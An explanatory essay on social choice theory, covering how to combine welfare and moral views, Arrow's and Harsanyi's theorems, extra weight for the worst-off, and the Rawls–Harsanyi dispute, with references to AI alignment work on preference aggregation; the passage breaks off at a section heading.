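# Combining the preferences of different groups and moral worldviews, and whether the worst-off or minority views should count for more

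## Whose welfare counts and whose moral views count

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, even when people disagree about them. A health department sets one budget for all its patients, and a parliament passes one abortion law for citizens who disagree about the moral standing of a fetus. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences, judgements or levels of welfare into one collective answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field began in eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting systems, and grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Philosophers have since applied its tools to disagreements between moral theories.

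In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) described social choice as relating group decisions to the "views and interests" of the group's members. A person's interests concern how well her own life goes, while her views concern what ought to happen to everybody. The two can conflict, as when a rich voter supports a higher tax on the rich, and an infant has interests but no moral views. A rule for combining people's welfare therefore takes different inputs from a rule for combining their moral views, and the two rules may not cover the same population.

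### Three kinds of preference

People use the word "preference" for both welfare and moral views, which obscures the difference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of building AI systems to satisfy people's preferences, separates three senses of the word. *Welfare preferences* are a person's preferences over outcomes as they affect only her own welfare. *All-things-considered preferences* are about overall goodness, including social and moral considerations. *Elicited preferences* are whatever preferences a particular technique, such as a survey or a rating task, draws out. Depending on the question, an elicited preference may reflect someone's welfare, her moral judgement or her verdict on a single quality.

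Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of chatbot developers who ask users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most users say yes. If the developers want to promote immediate welfare, counting every answer equally seems adequate. If they want to know what people think is right, taking legal and moral considerations into account, equal counting seems inappropriate, because users were asked only about personal enjoyment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto. They also describe a rating task in which most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, so a system trained on the majority's ratings will cause harm. They treat elicited preferences as evidence about what people care about, and argue that a rule for processing this evidence need not resemble the moral standard behind it.

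Combining welfare and moral views in one sum can also count some people twice. Suppose a mother ranks policies partly by how they affect her son. A planner who adds her all-things-considered preference to the son's welfare counts him twice, but counts an orphan only once. A planner who wants to add up welfare should therefore leave moral opinions out.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the central task for AI is to find fair principles that people with widely varying moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the correct moral view and act on it. Moral views might need combining even if people reasoned better. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisers would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether such advisers could still rank the options differently.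 If they could, even this account of moral truth would need a rule for combining moral preferences.

### Three groups and three options

An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns individual inputs into one collective result. Majority rule is a familiar example. A weighted majority rule multiplies each person's vote by some number before counting, and a dictatorship always follows the vote of one fixed person. The inputs can be votes, rankings or *utilities*, which are numbers that represent how good an outcome is for a person, or how good it is according to a person, group or moral theory.

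Suppose a health department must choose between three policies that affect three groups of equal size, with these utilities:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 101 | 101 | 1 | 203 | 1 |
| Y | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 51 |
| Z | 60 | 60 | 40 | 160 | 40 |

The numbers for X and Y come from a scenario in *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024), with the groups in a different order. Participants had to choose the "best compromise" between proposals for cutting the cost of medical visits. Z is an extra option between X and Y.

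The *utilitarian sum* picks the option with the largest total, which is X. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst-off party is best off, which is Y. Z comes second on both. X wins a majority vote because Groups 1 and 2 rank X first, Z second and Y last, while Group 3 ranks them in the reverse order.

Nearly everyone accepts the *Pareto principle*, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. But the principle doesn't settle any of the three pairs, because Group 3 disagrees with the others on each one. Hard social choices normally involve such disagreement, which is why the disputed rules matter.

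The table lists people's welfare, but their moral views could rank the policies differently. Members of Groups 1 and 2 might gain most from X and still judge that nobody should have 101 while others have 1. If everyone in Groups 1, 2 and 3 judged Y to be the right policy, applying the Pareto principle to moral views would select Y, although maximizing total welfare would still select X.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

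The total of 203 is meaningful only if a unit of utility for Group 1 is worth as much as a unit for Group 3. An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another. Moving from Y to X gives Groups 1 and 2 50 units each and takes 50 from Group 3. Suppose that Group 3's scale understates what its members feel, and its numbers should be tripled. The totals become 205 for X, 255 for Y and 240 for Z, so Y has the highest total, as it does with any factor above two. Rescaling doesn't change any group's own ranking of the options, so nobody can find the right factor by studying the groups one at a time.

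Summing welfare requires comparing gains and losses, such as whether Group 3 loses more than Group 1 gains. Theorists call these unit comparisons. Maximin requires level comparisons, such as whether Group 3 is worse off under X than Group 1 is under Y. People make rough comparisons of both kinds all the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a person who avoids some inconvenience by not wearing a mask and so gives someone else a severe illness, and they think the illness should clearly count for more. They add that such a comparison needs a moral justification, which the mathematics of utility does not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are harder to defend if welfare is a private feeling than if it consists of resources or the things a person is able to do.

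One way to avoid the direct judgement is *normalisation*, which rescales everyone's utilities to the same range. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, list several theorists who have derived a rule of this type, under which each person's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before they are averaged or added. In the example, Groups 1 and 2 would then give X a 1, Z a 0.18 and Y a 0, while Group 3 would give Y a 1, Z a 0.78 and X a 0. X still has the highest sum, with 2 against 1.14 for Z and 1 for Y. Maximin now selects Z instead of Y, because Z is the only option that no group scores at zero.

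That switch shows a drawback of the method. Group 1's 51 and Group 3's 1 have both become 0 only because each is the lowest score its group could get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint about tying comparisons to people's best and worst options: it is not obviously fair to treat a modest person who eats cheap food as being as well off as someone who is satisfied only with caviar. Normalisation makes the numbers comparable by stipulation, and choosing to do so is a moral judgement.

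### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, from 1951, is the main reason to doubt that working from rankings alone can avoid these problems. Arrow proved that with two or more people and three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet five conditions. The rule must accept every possible combination of individual rankings, produce a ranking that is complete and free of cycles, and obey the Pareto principle. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives), and no single person may dictate the result.

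Pairwise majority voting can produce a circular social ranking, as Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. If a third of the voters rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the remaining third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Borda's method avoids this by giving each option points for its place in each voter's ranking, but it breaks the independence condition. In a fifteen-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter changes her ranking but still prefers the same one of the two leading options, and the lead passes from one to the other.

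Arrow held that interpersonal comparisons of utility have no meaning, and his framework excludes them. Many readers concluded that this exclusion caused the impossibility. Rankings alone do not show whether X ruins Group 3 or slightly annoys it, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot take the difference into account. Sen showed in 1970 that including information about the strength of each person's preferences does not help if nobody may compare strengths between people. Comparable utilities became attractive after Arrow because allowing comparisons removes the impossibility. Maximin meets the remaining conditions if utility levels are comparable, and the utilitarian sum meets them if gains and losses are.

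This inference is weaker than it once seemed. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, reports that most social choice theorists now think workable rules become possible if we either allow interpersonal comparisons of welfare or give up the independence condition. He grants that welfare comparisons are not strictly necessary, but argues that giving up independence also amounts to allowing some interpersonal comparison, of welfare or of something else.

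A more modest response is to do without a complete ranking. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) proposes that AI systems respect the rankings that a society generally agrees on and accept that society gives no instruction on other questions. This works for settled matters such as the value of saving lives, but it gives no guidance on X, Y and Z, where a third of the population disagrees with the majority on every pair.

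Arrow's result also applies to rankings that express moral views, where it is harder to avoid the result by assuming that utilities are comparable. Similar nervous systems give us some basis for comparing two people's pain. It is much less clear what would make a unit of value on a utilitarian's view equal to a unit on the view of someone who believes in inviolable rights. Moore and colleagues list this as a drawback of the utilitarian sum, which needs such comparisons but has no obvious justification for them.

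### Before and after a risk resolves

Most policies have uncertain effects, so several of the ideas above can be applied either *ex ante*, to people's prospects before a risk resolves, or *ex post*, to how they fare afterwards. If a fair lottery decides which group in the example receives the 1 under X, each group has two chances in three of getting 101, and an expected utility of about 68. If expected utility guides their preferences, everyone prefers this lottery to the certain 51 under Y, and the Pareto principle, applied ex ante, favours it. But the group that loses will end up with 1, so someone who applies maximin ex post will choose Y, even though everyone concerned prefers the lottery.

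Mongin and Pivato treat this clash between ex ante and ex post ideas of equality as a major problem, and they sort the proposed solutions into purely ex ante, purely ex post and compromise solutions. *Assessing risky social situations* illustrates a problem with the purely ex ante approach, which looks only at people's prospects, using the case of a climate change that is sure to do harm, although nobody knows whom it will hurt. If each person's chances of gain and loss balance out, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless, even though she knows she will call it a catastrophe when it happens.

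Unanimity before the outcome is known is also weaker evidence when people hold different beliefs. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. There may be no single set of probabilities that makes the duel a good bet for both, and in that case their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight.

### Four kinds of extra weight

In the table, counting Group 3's utilities three times moves the sum from X to Y. Someone might want to give a party such extra weight for at least four different reasons, which often favour different people.

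Giving extra weight to the *welfare of the worst-off* means counting a benefit for more because the person who receives it is badly off. Maximin is the extreme version, and prioritarianism is the milder view that gains matter more the worse off the recipient is. The weight applies to what happens to people, so it can be assigned without asking their opinion.

Giving more weight to the *opinions of the worst-off* gives them more say in the decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss versions of this for judgements about harm. A developer might choose raters from among the people the harm would affect most directly, or even place all the weight on the person with the strongest objection. The reason for choosing the most affected people can be moral, or it can be that they tend to know more about the harm. The second reason doesn't apply if they know no more than anyone else.

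Giving extra weight to *groups regardless of size* treats each group as a unit. In their formulas, Moore and colleagues weight each group's utility by the number of people in it. If those weights were equal for a group of ten and a group of a thousand, each member of the small group would have a hundred times the influence of a member of the large one. This would violate anonymity, the requirement that it make no difference which person cast which vote. The small group need not be poor or share a moral outlook.

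Giving extra weight to *rare worldviews* means counting a set of moral commitments for more because few people hold it. Those people may be prosperous, and they may be spread across every group in the table. Someone might want this extra weight because she thinks a rare view may contain a truth that common views miss, or because she does not want the rare view to disappear from public decisions.

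A person can accept one of these without accepting the others. For example, a councillor in a river town might support a flood wall over a concert hall because the poorest residents live on the street that floods, and she thinks keeping their homes dry matters more than an equal benefit to people in wealthy districts. She might still insist that every resident get exactly one vote on whether to allow a casino. Her colleague might value equal benefits equally, whoever receives them, but want the street's residents to have extra votes on the wall's design because they know the river.

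## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding up preferences

All four kinds of extra weight depart from a sum that counts every unit of utility equally. The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he showed that if a society handles risk rationally and respects its members' unanimous preferences between gambles, it must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) that Mill and Sidgwick had taken it for granted that utilities should be added up.

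### Utilities from gambles

The theorem relies on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which has four axioms. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third never changes which of the two is better. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by their *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

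The axioms also provide a way to measure utility. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we assign these utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then a strawberry has a utility of 0.7 for her. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so this number doesn't show whether she enjoys strawberries more than her neighbour does.

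### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms, and so do society's. Society also obeys the Pareto principle ex ante: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, society ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, society ranks it higher. It follows that numbers a₁, …, aₙ exist such that society ranks options by

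W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, and so on. The weights are all positive. (In 1955 Harsanyi assumed only that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, which leaves room for zero or negative weights.)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. An apple has utility *a* for Ann, and a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob. On society's scale, giving both of them bananas has utility 1, and giving both coconuts has utility 0. The task is to find *x*, the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

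Suppose Ann and Bob face one of two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple in either gamble, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the gambles, so society must be indifferent too, and the gambles must have equal expected social utility. Since coconuts for both count as 0, *x*, the social utility of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob, must equal the social utility of an apple for Ann alone plus that of a strawberry for Bob alone.

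We still need to find those two numbers. Let *w* be the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a probability *a* of getting a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so an apple for Ann alone is worth *a* × *w*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob alone is worth *s* × *v*, where *v* is the social utility of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. So *x* = *aw* + *sv*, which is a weighted sum of *a* and *s*.

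The argument rests mainly on comparing the two coin gambles. Ann and Bob win or lose together in the first, while exactly one of them wins in the second. An egalitarian might care about this difference, but neither Ann nor Bob has any reason of their own to, so under the Pareto principle society can't prefer one gamble to the other because of it.

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can go together with any outcome for Bob, which Harsanyi did not make explicit until 1992. The theorem holds without this assumption, though the weights may then not be unique. Similar results hold when some of the other premises are weakened. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows society to violate the Pareto conditions by up to a fixed margin, and proves that its utility function still lies within half that margin of a weighted sum. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s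 Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop the requirement that people and society can rank every pair of options, and obtain a set of weighted sums instead of a single one.

### A coin toss for two people

The theorem puts pressure on every rule that combines utilities in some other way. Suppose that a fair coin will give two people utilities of either (100, 1) or (1, 100), and that the alternative is (40, 40) for certain. Each person expects 50.5 from the coin, so both prefer it. A planner who looks at how people fare after the toss would score the options as follows:

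| Rule | Coin, whichever way it lands | Sure option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 101 | 80 | Coin |
| Product of utilities | 100 | 1,600 | Sure option |
| Sum of square roots | 11 | 12.6 | Sure option |

The product and the sum of square roots both favour equality, and both overrule the two people whom the decision affects.

The planner could instead multiply people's expected utilities before the toss. The coin toss then scores 50.5 × 50.5, or about 2,550, and beats the sure option. But under the same rule, (100, 1) and (1, 100) each score 100 when they are certain. The planner is therefore indifferent between the two outcomes but strongly prefers a coin toss between them, which violates independence. A supporter of multiplying utilities has to give up either independence or unanimity about gambles.

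Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles, because the planner already knows that one of the two people will end up with 1. Still, a planner who picks the sure option for their sake has to explain why her concern for them should override what both want for themselves.

### The impartial observer

In 1953, Harsanyi had published another argument for adding up preferences. He imagined a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, with that person's tastes and other traits, and held that one option is morally better than another if this observer would prefer it. With *n* people, she has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, so her expected utility is the average of theirs. For a fixed population, the average ranks options the same way as the total. She would prefer utilities of (100, 1), which average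 50.5, to (40, 40), which average 40. John Rawls imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance" but drew a conclusion much more favourable to the worst-off.

To make this choice, the observer has to decide whether they would rather be Ann, with Ann's tastes, or Bob, with Bob's tastes. Philosophers call preferences of this kind *extended preferences*. For example, Agnes may prefer being herself and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. If everyone had the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi believed, this shared ranking could supply the missing interpersonal comparisons.

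Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine what happens if people's extended preferences differ. Someone then has to combine them, and a version of Arrow's problem returns. Adler had proposed that one life counts as at least as good as another only when everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Under this rule, a single informed person who regards education as a curse would prevent us from ranking an educated life above an otherwise similar one without education. In any medium-sized country, almost no two lives would be comparable.

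Greaves and Lederman prove that the problem extends beyond Adler's rule. Their theorem covers every rule that respects unanimity, treats people alike, produces a transitive relation of "better off than", satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives and works for sufficiently diverse preferences. Any such rule gives each person a veto, so if she prefers one life to another, the rule cannot rank the second as better. Unlike Arrow, they do not assume that the final ranking is complete. Sen's point about the strength of preferences also applies here, as long as the independence condition is kept.

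Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up that condition. This would allow Borda's method, which gives an option points for its position in each person's ranking. But anyone who accepts giving weight to position could compare people by the positions in their ordinary preferences, without using extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman think the Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the ranking that conflicts with individuals' rankings on the fewest pairs, is a more promising model. Nobody has yet worked out the version they need for utilities, and they believe extended preferences fail anyway because of other problems. Without shared extended preferences, each impartial observer still adds up utilities, but different observers convert Ann's units of utility into Bob's at different rates.

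### Where the weights come from

The 1955 theorem has a similar gap, because its premises do not determine *w* and *v*. A society that gave Ann a weight of 0.99 and Bob 0.01 would satisfy all the premises. Any positive weights favour the coin in the coin toss example, but the weights do matter in a choice between (100, 1) for certain and (40, 40). The first person gains 60 from (100, 1) and the second loses 39, so the weighted sum is higher for (40, 40) when the second person's weight is more than about 1.54 times the first's.

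Harsanyi argued by analogy with belief that a moral person has to act as if she compared people's utilities, just as a rational person has to act as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she has no objective basis for them. This shows that a planner cannot avoid having weights, but it doesn't help her find the right ones. To determine the weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. The same utility function then applies to everybody, and all weights are equal. The principle presupposes that we can compare levels of welfare between people, so the comparison is a further moral premise.

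The theorem's premises therefore allow extra weight for a particular person or group, such as tripling the utilities of Group 3 in the health department's table. They rule out tripling the weight of whoever turns out worst off, because each weight has to stay the same across all outcomes.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles, and that nothing in the theorem connects them with amounts of welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of welfare each with one in which they have 10 and 0. Total welfare is the same in both, but the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second. A society that adds up utilities, as the theorem requires, therefore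 ranks the first outcome higher and gives priority to people with less welfare.

The coin example counts against adding square roots only if the numbers 100, 1 and 40 already represent people's preferences between gambles. If they were instead amounts of welfare, and both people valued gambles by the average square root of welfare, each would value the coin at 5.5 and the sure option at 6.3. Both would choose the sure option, and adding square roots would also rank it higher.

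Reaching utilitarianism also requires Bernoulli's hypothesis, John Broome's name for the claim that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it offers at least as much expected welfare. Broome concedes that this looks implausible at first, since it implies that an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing it all is no worse than keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence, that impartiality already requires the same attitude to risk for everyone, and that risk neutrality seems privileged among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical. This is a weak reason, because a moderate caution shared by everyone would satisfy the theorem's premises equally well.

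Broome and Hilary Greaves have explored a different reply, on which welfare has no natural unit. If one box is "twice the size" of another, it might have twice the length, face area or volume. Differences in welfare may be similarly vague, and we could then make them precise by using the utility scale, on which total welfare is the right measure by construction. But there are rival scales, such as the one health economists use when they ask how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health.

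Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) develop a suggestion by Sen. They start with a utilitarian ranking of risk-free options, which adds up welfare on a scale given in advance, and assume that someone can extend this ranking to gambles while obeying Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that any observer who obeys the conditions must then evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum. A critic who thinks that people are rightly cautious about their own welfare can reject the assumption because it rules out such caution.

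Even on Sen's reading, the theorem implies that society should give the worse off priority to the same degree that people's prospects should be judged with caution about welfare. If no caution is warranted, society should be neutral about inequality in welfare. Anyone who wants to give the worse off more priority than the theorem implies has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

### Fair chances

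In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that society's preferences need not satisfy the independence axiom. A utilitarian who weights two people equally is indifferent between (100, 1) for certain and the coin toss between (100, 1) and (1, 100), because both have an expected total of 101. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance at 100, whereas the certain outcome gives her none.

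Defenders of the theorem can answer that unfair treatment is itself bad for a person. Losing a fair coin toss is then a different outcome from losing by decree, so independence no longer requires the planner to be indifferent between tossing a coin and deciding by decree. This protects the axiom, but it requires the description of each outcome to include how it came about, and fairness to count as part of a person's welfare even if she does not mind how the planner chose.

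They can also ask what Diamond's planner would do after the coin lands on heads. She now faces (100, 1) for certain and could toss again. If a toss was better before, it seems better now, and she could keep tossing forever. Diamond's supporters will reply that the second person has already had a chance. That is reasonable, but it too makes the value of an outcome depend on its history, which is close to the first answer. A planner who values outcomes this way can still add up preferences and toss the coin.

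### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

In Harsanyi's gambles, everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose instead that people disagree about them, as the two duellists did. Ann is 90% sure that a coin will land on heads, and Bob is 90% sure that it will land on tails. A bet would give Ann 60 and Bob nothing on heads, and the reverse on tails. Without the bet, each has 40. Both expect 54 from the bet and want to take it, although it lowers their total from 80 to 60 whichever way the coin lands. A society that respected their shared preference for the bet would knowingly choose the lower total.

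Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto principle only when people agree because of shared beliefs. They show that this weaker condition still makes society's utility a linear combination of individual utilities, and its probabilities a linear combination of individual probabilities. No mixture of Ann's and Bob's beliefs makes the bet in the example worth taking, so society can turn it down. Harsanyi's conclusion needs little change to meet this objection, but a planner can no longer treat every unanimous vote for a risky policy as binding.

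### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. If a thousand people each lose 10 units of utility and the monster gains 10,001, the transfer increases the equally weighted sum, and another transfer like it would increase the sum again.

In a comment on an online essay about the theorem, Nebel noted that this argument needs assumptions beyond Harsanyi's premises, such as that utilities have no upper limit. If everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1 and all weights are equal, the monster can never gain more than 1, so its gain cannot outweigh a loss of 0.01 to each of a thousand people. However, this kind of rescaling means that nobody can have more at stake overall than anyone else, which Greaves and Lederman list as a possible objection to it.

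Another response is to accept that the monster should get the resources. In *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post that applies the theorem to a plan for advanced AI, AlexMennen argues that our intuitions about distributing good things may mislead us about distributing utility. Money usually does more for the poor than for the rich, so adding up utilities already favours sharing money. The monster is by definition an exception, and our experience with ordinary people may be a poor guide to it. This weakens the objection, but many critics would still think it wrong for a thousand people to lose everything to one.

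### Preferences about other people's lives

The theorem applies to any preferences that satisfy the axioms, including preferences about how others fare. In the earlier example of the mother whose son may be counted twice, the planner might have to choose between giving 10 units of welfare to the son and 15 to an orphan. If the mother's utility includes her son's welfare in full, helping him adds 10 to his utility and 10 to hers, so the sum favours him by 20 to 15 even though the orphan would gain more. Adjusting the weights does not solve this, because if the mother keeps her full weight, the planner can remove the double counting only by giving the son's own utility a weight of zero, which the Pareto principle forbids.

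A better remedy is to add up what is good for each person instead of what each person prefers, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do, following Broome. The orphan then wins by 15 to 10. Harsanyi himself later excluded some preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. But someone still has to decide which of a person's concerns are part of her own good. A mother's life does go worse if her son suffers, for example, so counting her grief once is not double counting.

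### Attitudes to risk and future people

Expected utility theory can also be challenged as an account of individual choice. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. In her formula, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus *r*(*p*) times the difference between the two, where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², each person in the coin example values the toss at 1 + 0.25 × 99 = 25.75, so both prefer the certain 40.

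Buchak also holds that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk, or the most cautious reasonable one if we don't know theirs. Since we don't know the attitudes of future people, she favours very cautious policies on matters such as climate change. Richard Pettigrew applied the idea to human survival, which is a gamble that might go terribly wrong. He showed in a simplified model that a sufficiently cautious total utilitarian should prefer to bring about voluntary extinction, and he took this as a reason to distrust this kind of argument.

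Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk supports neither conclusion. A planner who uses Buchak's theory can add up welfare within each outcome and then apply caution to the totals, or work out what each gamble is worth to each person and add up the results. In the coin example, a planner using the first method chooses the toss, because its total is 101 however the coin lands. A planner using the second chooses the sure option, by 80 to 51.5. An earlier version with the same title, Mogensen (2022), has a similar example, in which two people either get 5 each for certain or face a coin toss that gives one of them 11 and the other 0.

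Mogensen argues that respect requires the second method. In his main example, a planner chooses between two options in a lottery, which differ only in which prizes Afryea and Beom-seok each receive on certain tickets. Each ticket yields the same set of prizes under both options, so a planner who cares only about outcomes should be indifferent. But both people, being cautious in Buchak's sense, prefer the same option. If the planner picks the other, she can hardly claim to have respected their attitudes. Pettigrew answered that only the choice of *r* has to be justifiable to the people affected, and that morality settles the rest. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because the planner could offer the same defence whatever *r* they had.

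The method that respect requires cannot be applied when a choice affects who will exist, because it needs a value for each person's prospects, and on Mogensen's view a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she never lives. The planner could count only people who are certain to exist, but then the principle has little bearing on the distant future. The planner could instead assign non-existence a welfare of zero, as some philosophers do, but Mogensen finds this not credible.

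She could also value each person's prospects on the condition that a given population exists, and then apply caution across the possible populations. Mogensen tests this proposal with two gambles, each with three equally likely states. The gambles are identical except that the second adds a person whose life is worth living in one state. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the first gamble scores 6.67 and the second 4.56. The second scores lower because the added person makes two states contain the same population, so the calculation groups those states and applies caution twice.

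Mogensen says he knows of no principle that works, but he does not claim to have proved that none could, and anyone who accepts that people who never exist have zero welfare can avoid his conclusion. Ordinary expected utility does better here because the expected total of welfare is well defined even when the population varies. But Harsanyi's Pareto premise also compares each person's prospects, and on Mogensen's view people who may never live have no prospects to compare. Including them in the sum requires premises that the 1955 theorem does not contain.

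## Extra weight for the welfare of the worst-off

Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone, adds up utilities. John Rawls's version of the choice, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), leads to a principle that judges inequalities only by their effect on the worst-off. Rawls asked which rules people would agree on for the main institutions of their society if a veil of ignorance hid their own wealth, class and talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this situation as Rawls's account of the moral point of view on questions of justice. Rawls thought people in it would first protect equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then adopt the *difference principle*, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. High pay for surgeons, for example, is just if every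 other pay scale would leave the poorest worse off.

Rawls measured advantage mainly by resources such as income and wealth. If we apply his principle to utilities instead, it becomes maximin, which ranks Y first in the health department's table. But suppose the department could add a clinic to Y that raises Group 1 from 51 to 90 without making anyone else worse off. Another group is also at 51, so the lowest utility stays the same, and maximin ranks Y no higher with the clinic than without it.

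*Leximin* fixes this by comparing the worst-off under each option first, then the second-worst-off if the worst-off are tied, and so on. The two lowest positions are at 51 with or without the clinic, so leximin favours the clinic because the third-lowest position is higher with it. Rawls preferred this version where ties matter. Leximin still rules out lowering the worst-off person's welfare by even 0.01, however large the gain to people above her.

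### Harsanyi's attack and Rawls's replies

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, disputed that people behind the veil of ignorance should choose by maximin. Suppose a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, which she can reach in time only by plane. The plane could crash and kill her, which is worse than having a bad job, so under maximin she should stay, however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, she should never cross a street. Harsanyi argued that following maximin means treating the worst outcome as nearly certain, and he saw no reason for people behind the veil to think they would almost certainly be the worst-off.

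Rawls denied that the choice behind the veil is an ordinary gamble. The New Yorker can look up how often planes crash, but people behind the veil have no evidence about which place in society they will occupy, and Rawls objected to using probabilities without such evidence. He also thought the people choosing could justify maximin more easily to others, including their descendants.

Harsanyi answered the first point with the example of a bet. Someone must choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins an election and receiving $100 if the candidate loses. If he chooses the first, he is acting as if the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning, and if he chooses the second, at most a 50% chance. This is true even if he refuses to state a probability. On the second point, Harsanyi thought that a descendant who had to go without a life-saving drug because his ancestor had favoured the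 worst-off would also have a legitimate complaint.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) further separated maximin as a criterion of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. He called them "two very different things" and gave reasons for the first that do not depend on the second.

That answers the Chicago job example, but some of Harsanyi's other examples involve no gamble. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle implies that the cancer patient should get the drug, because that patient is worse off. Rawls replied that he meant the principle for the large institutions of a society, not for a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi pointed out that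 a national health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality should change. Rawls could still say that his principle covers income and wealth and that other principles govern medical care, but someone who applies maximin to welfare itself could not.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, and that neither made a technical error about rational choice. On his reading, Harsanyi's assumption that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone expresses an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. In a footnote that supports this reading, Harsanyi himself allowed that the equal chances might simply express the moral principle that everyone's interests get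 the same weight. If so, a critic who thinks the worst-off have a stronger claim can reject the equal chances without being irrational, and the veil gives the utilitarian sum no independent support.

### What people choose behind a veil

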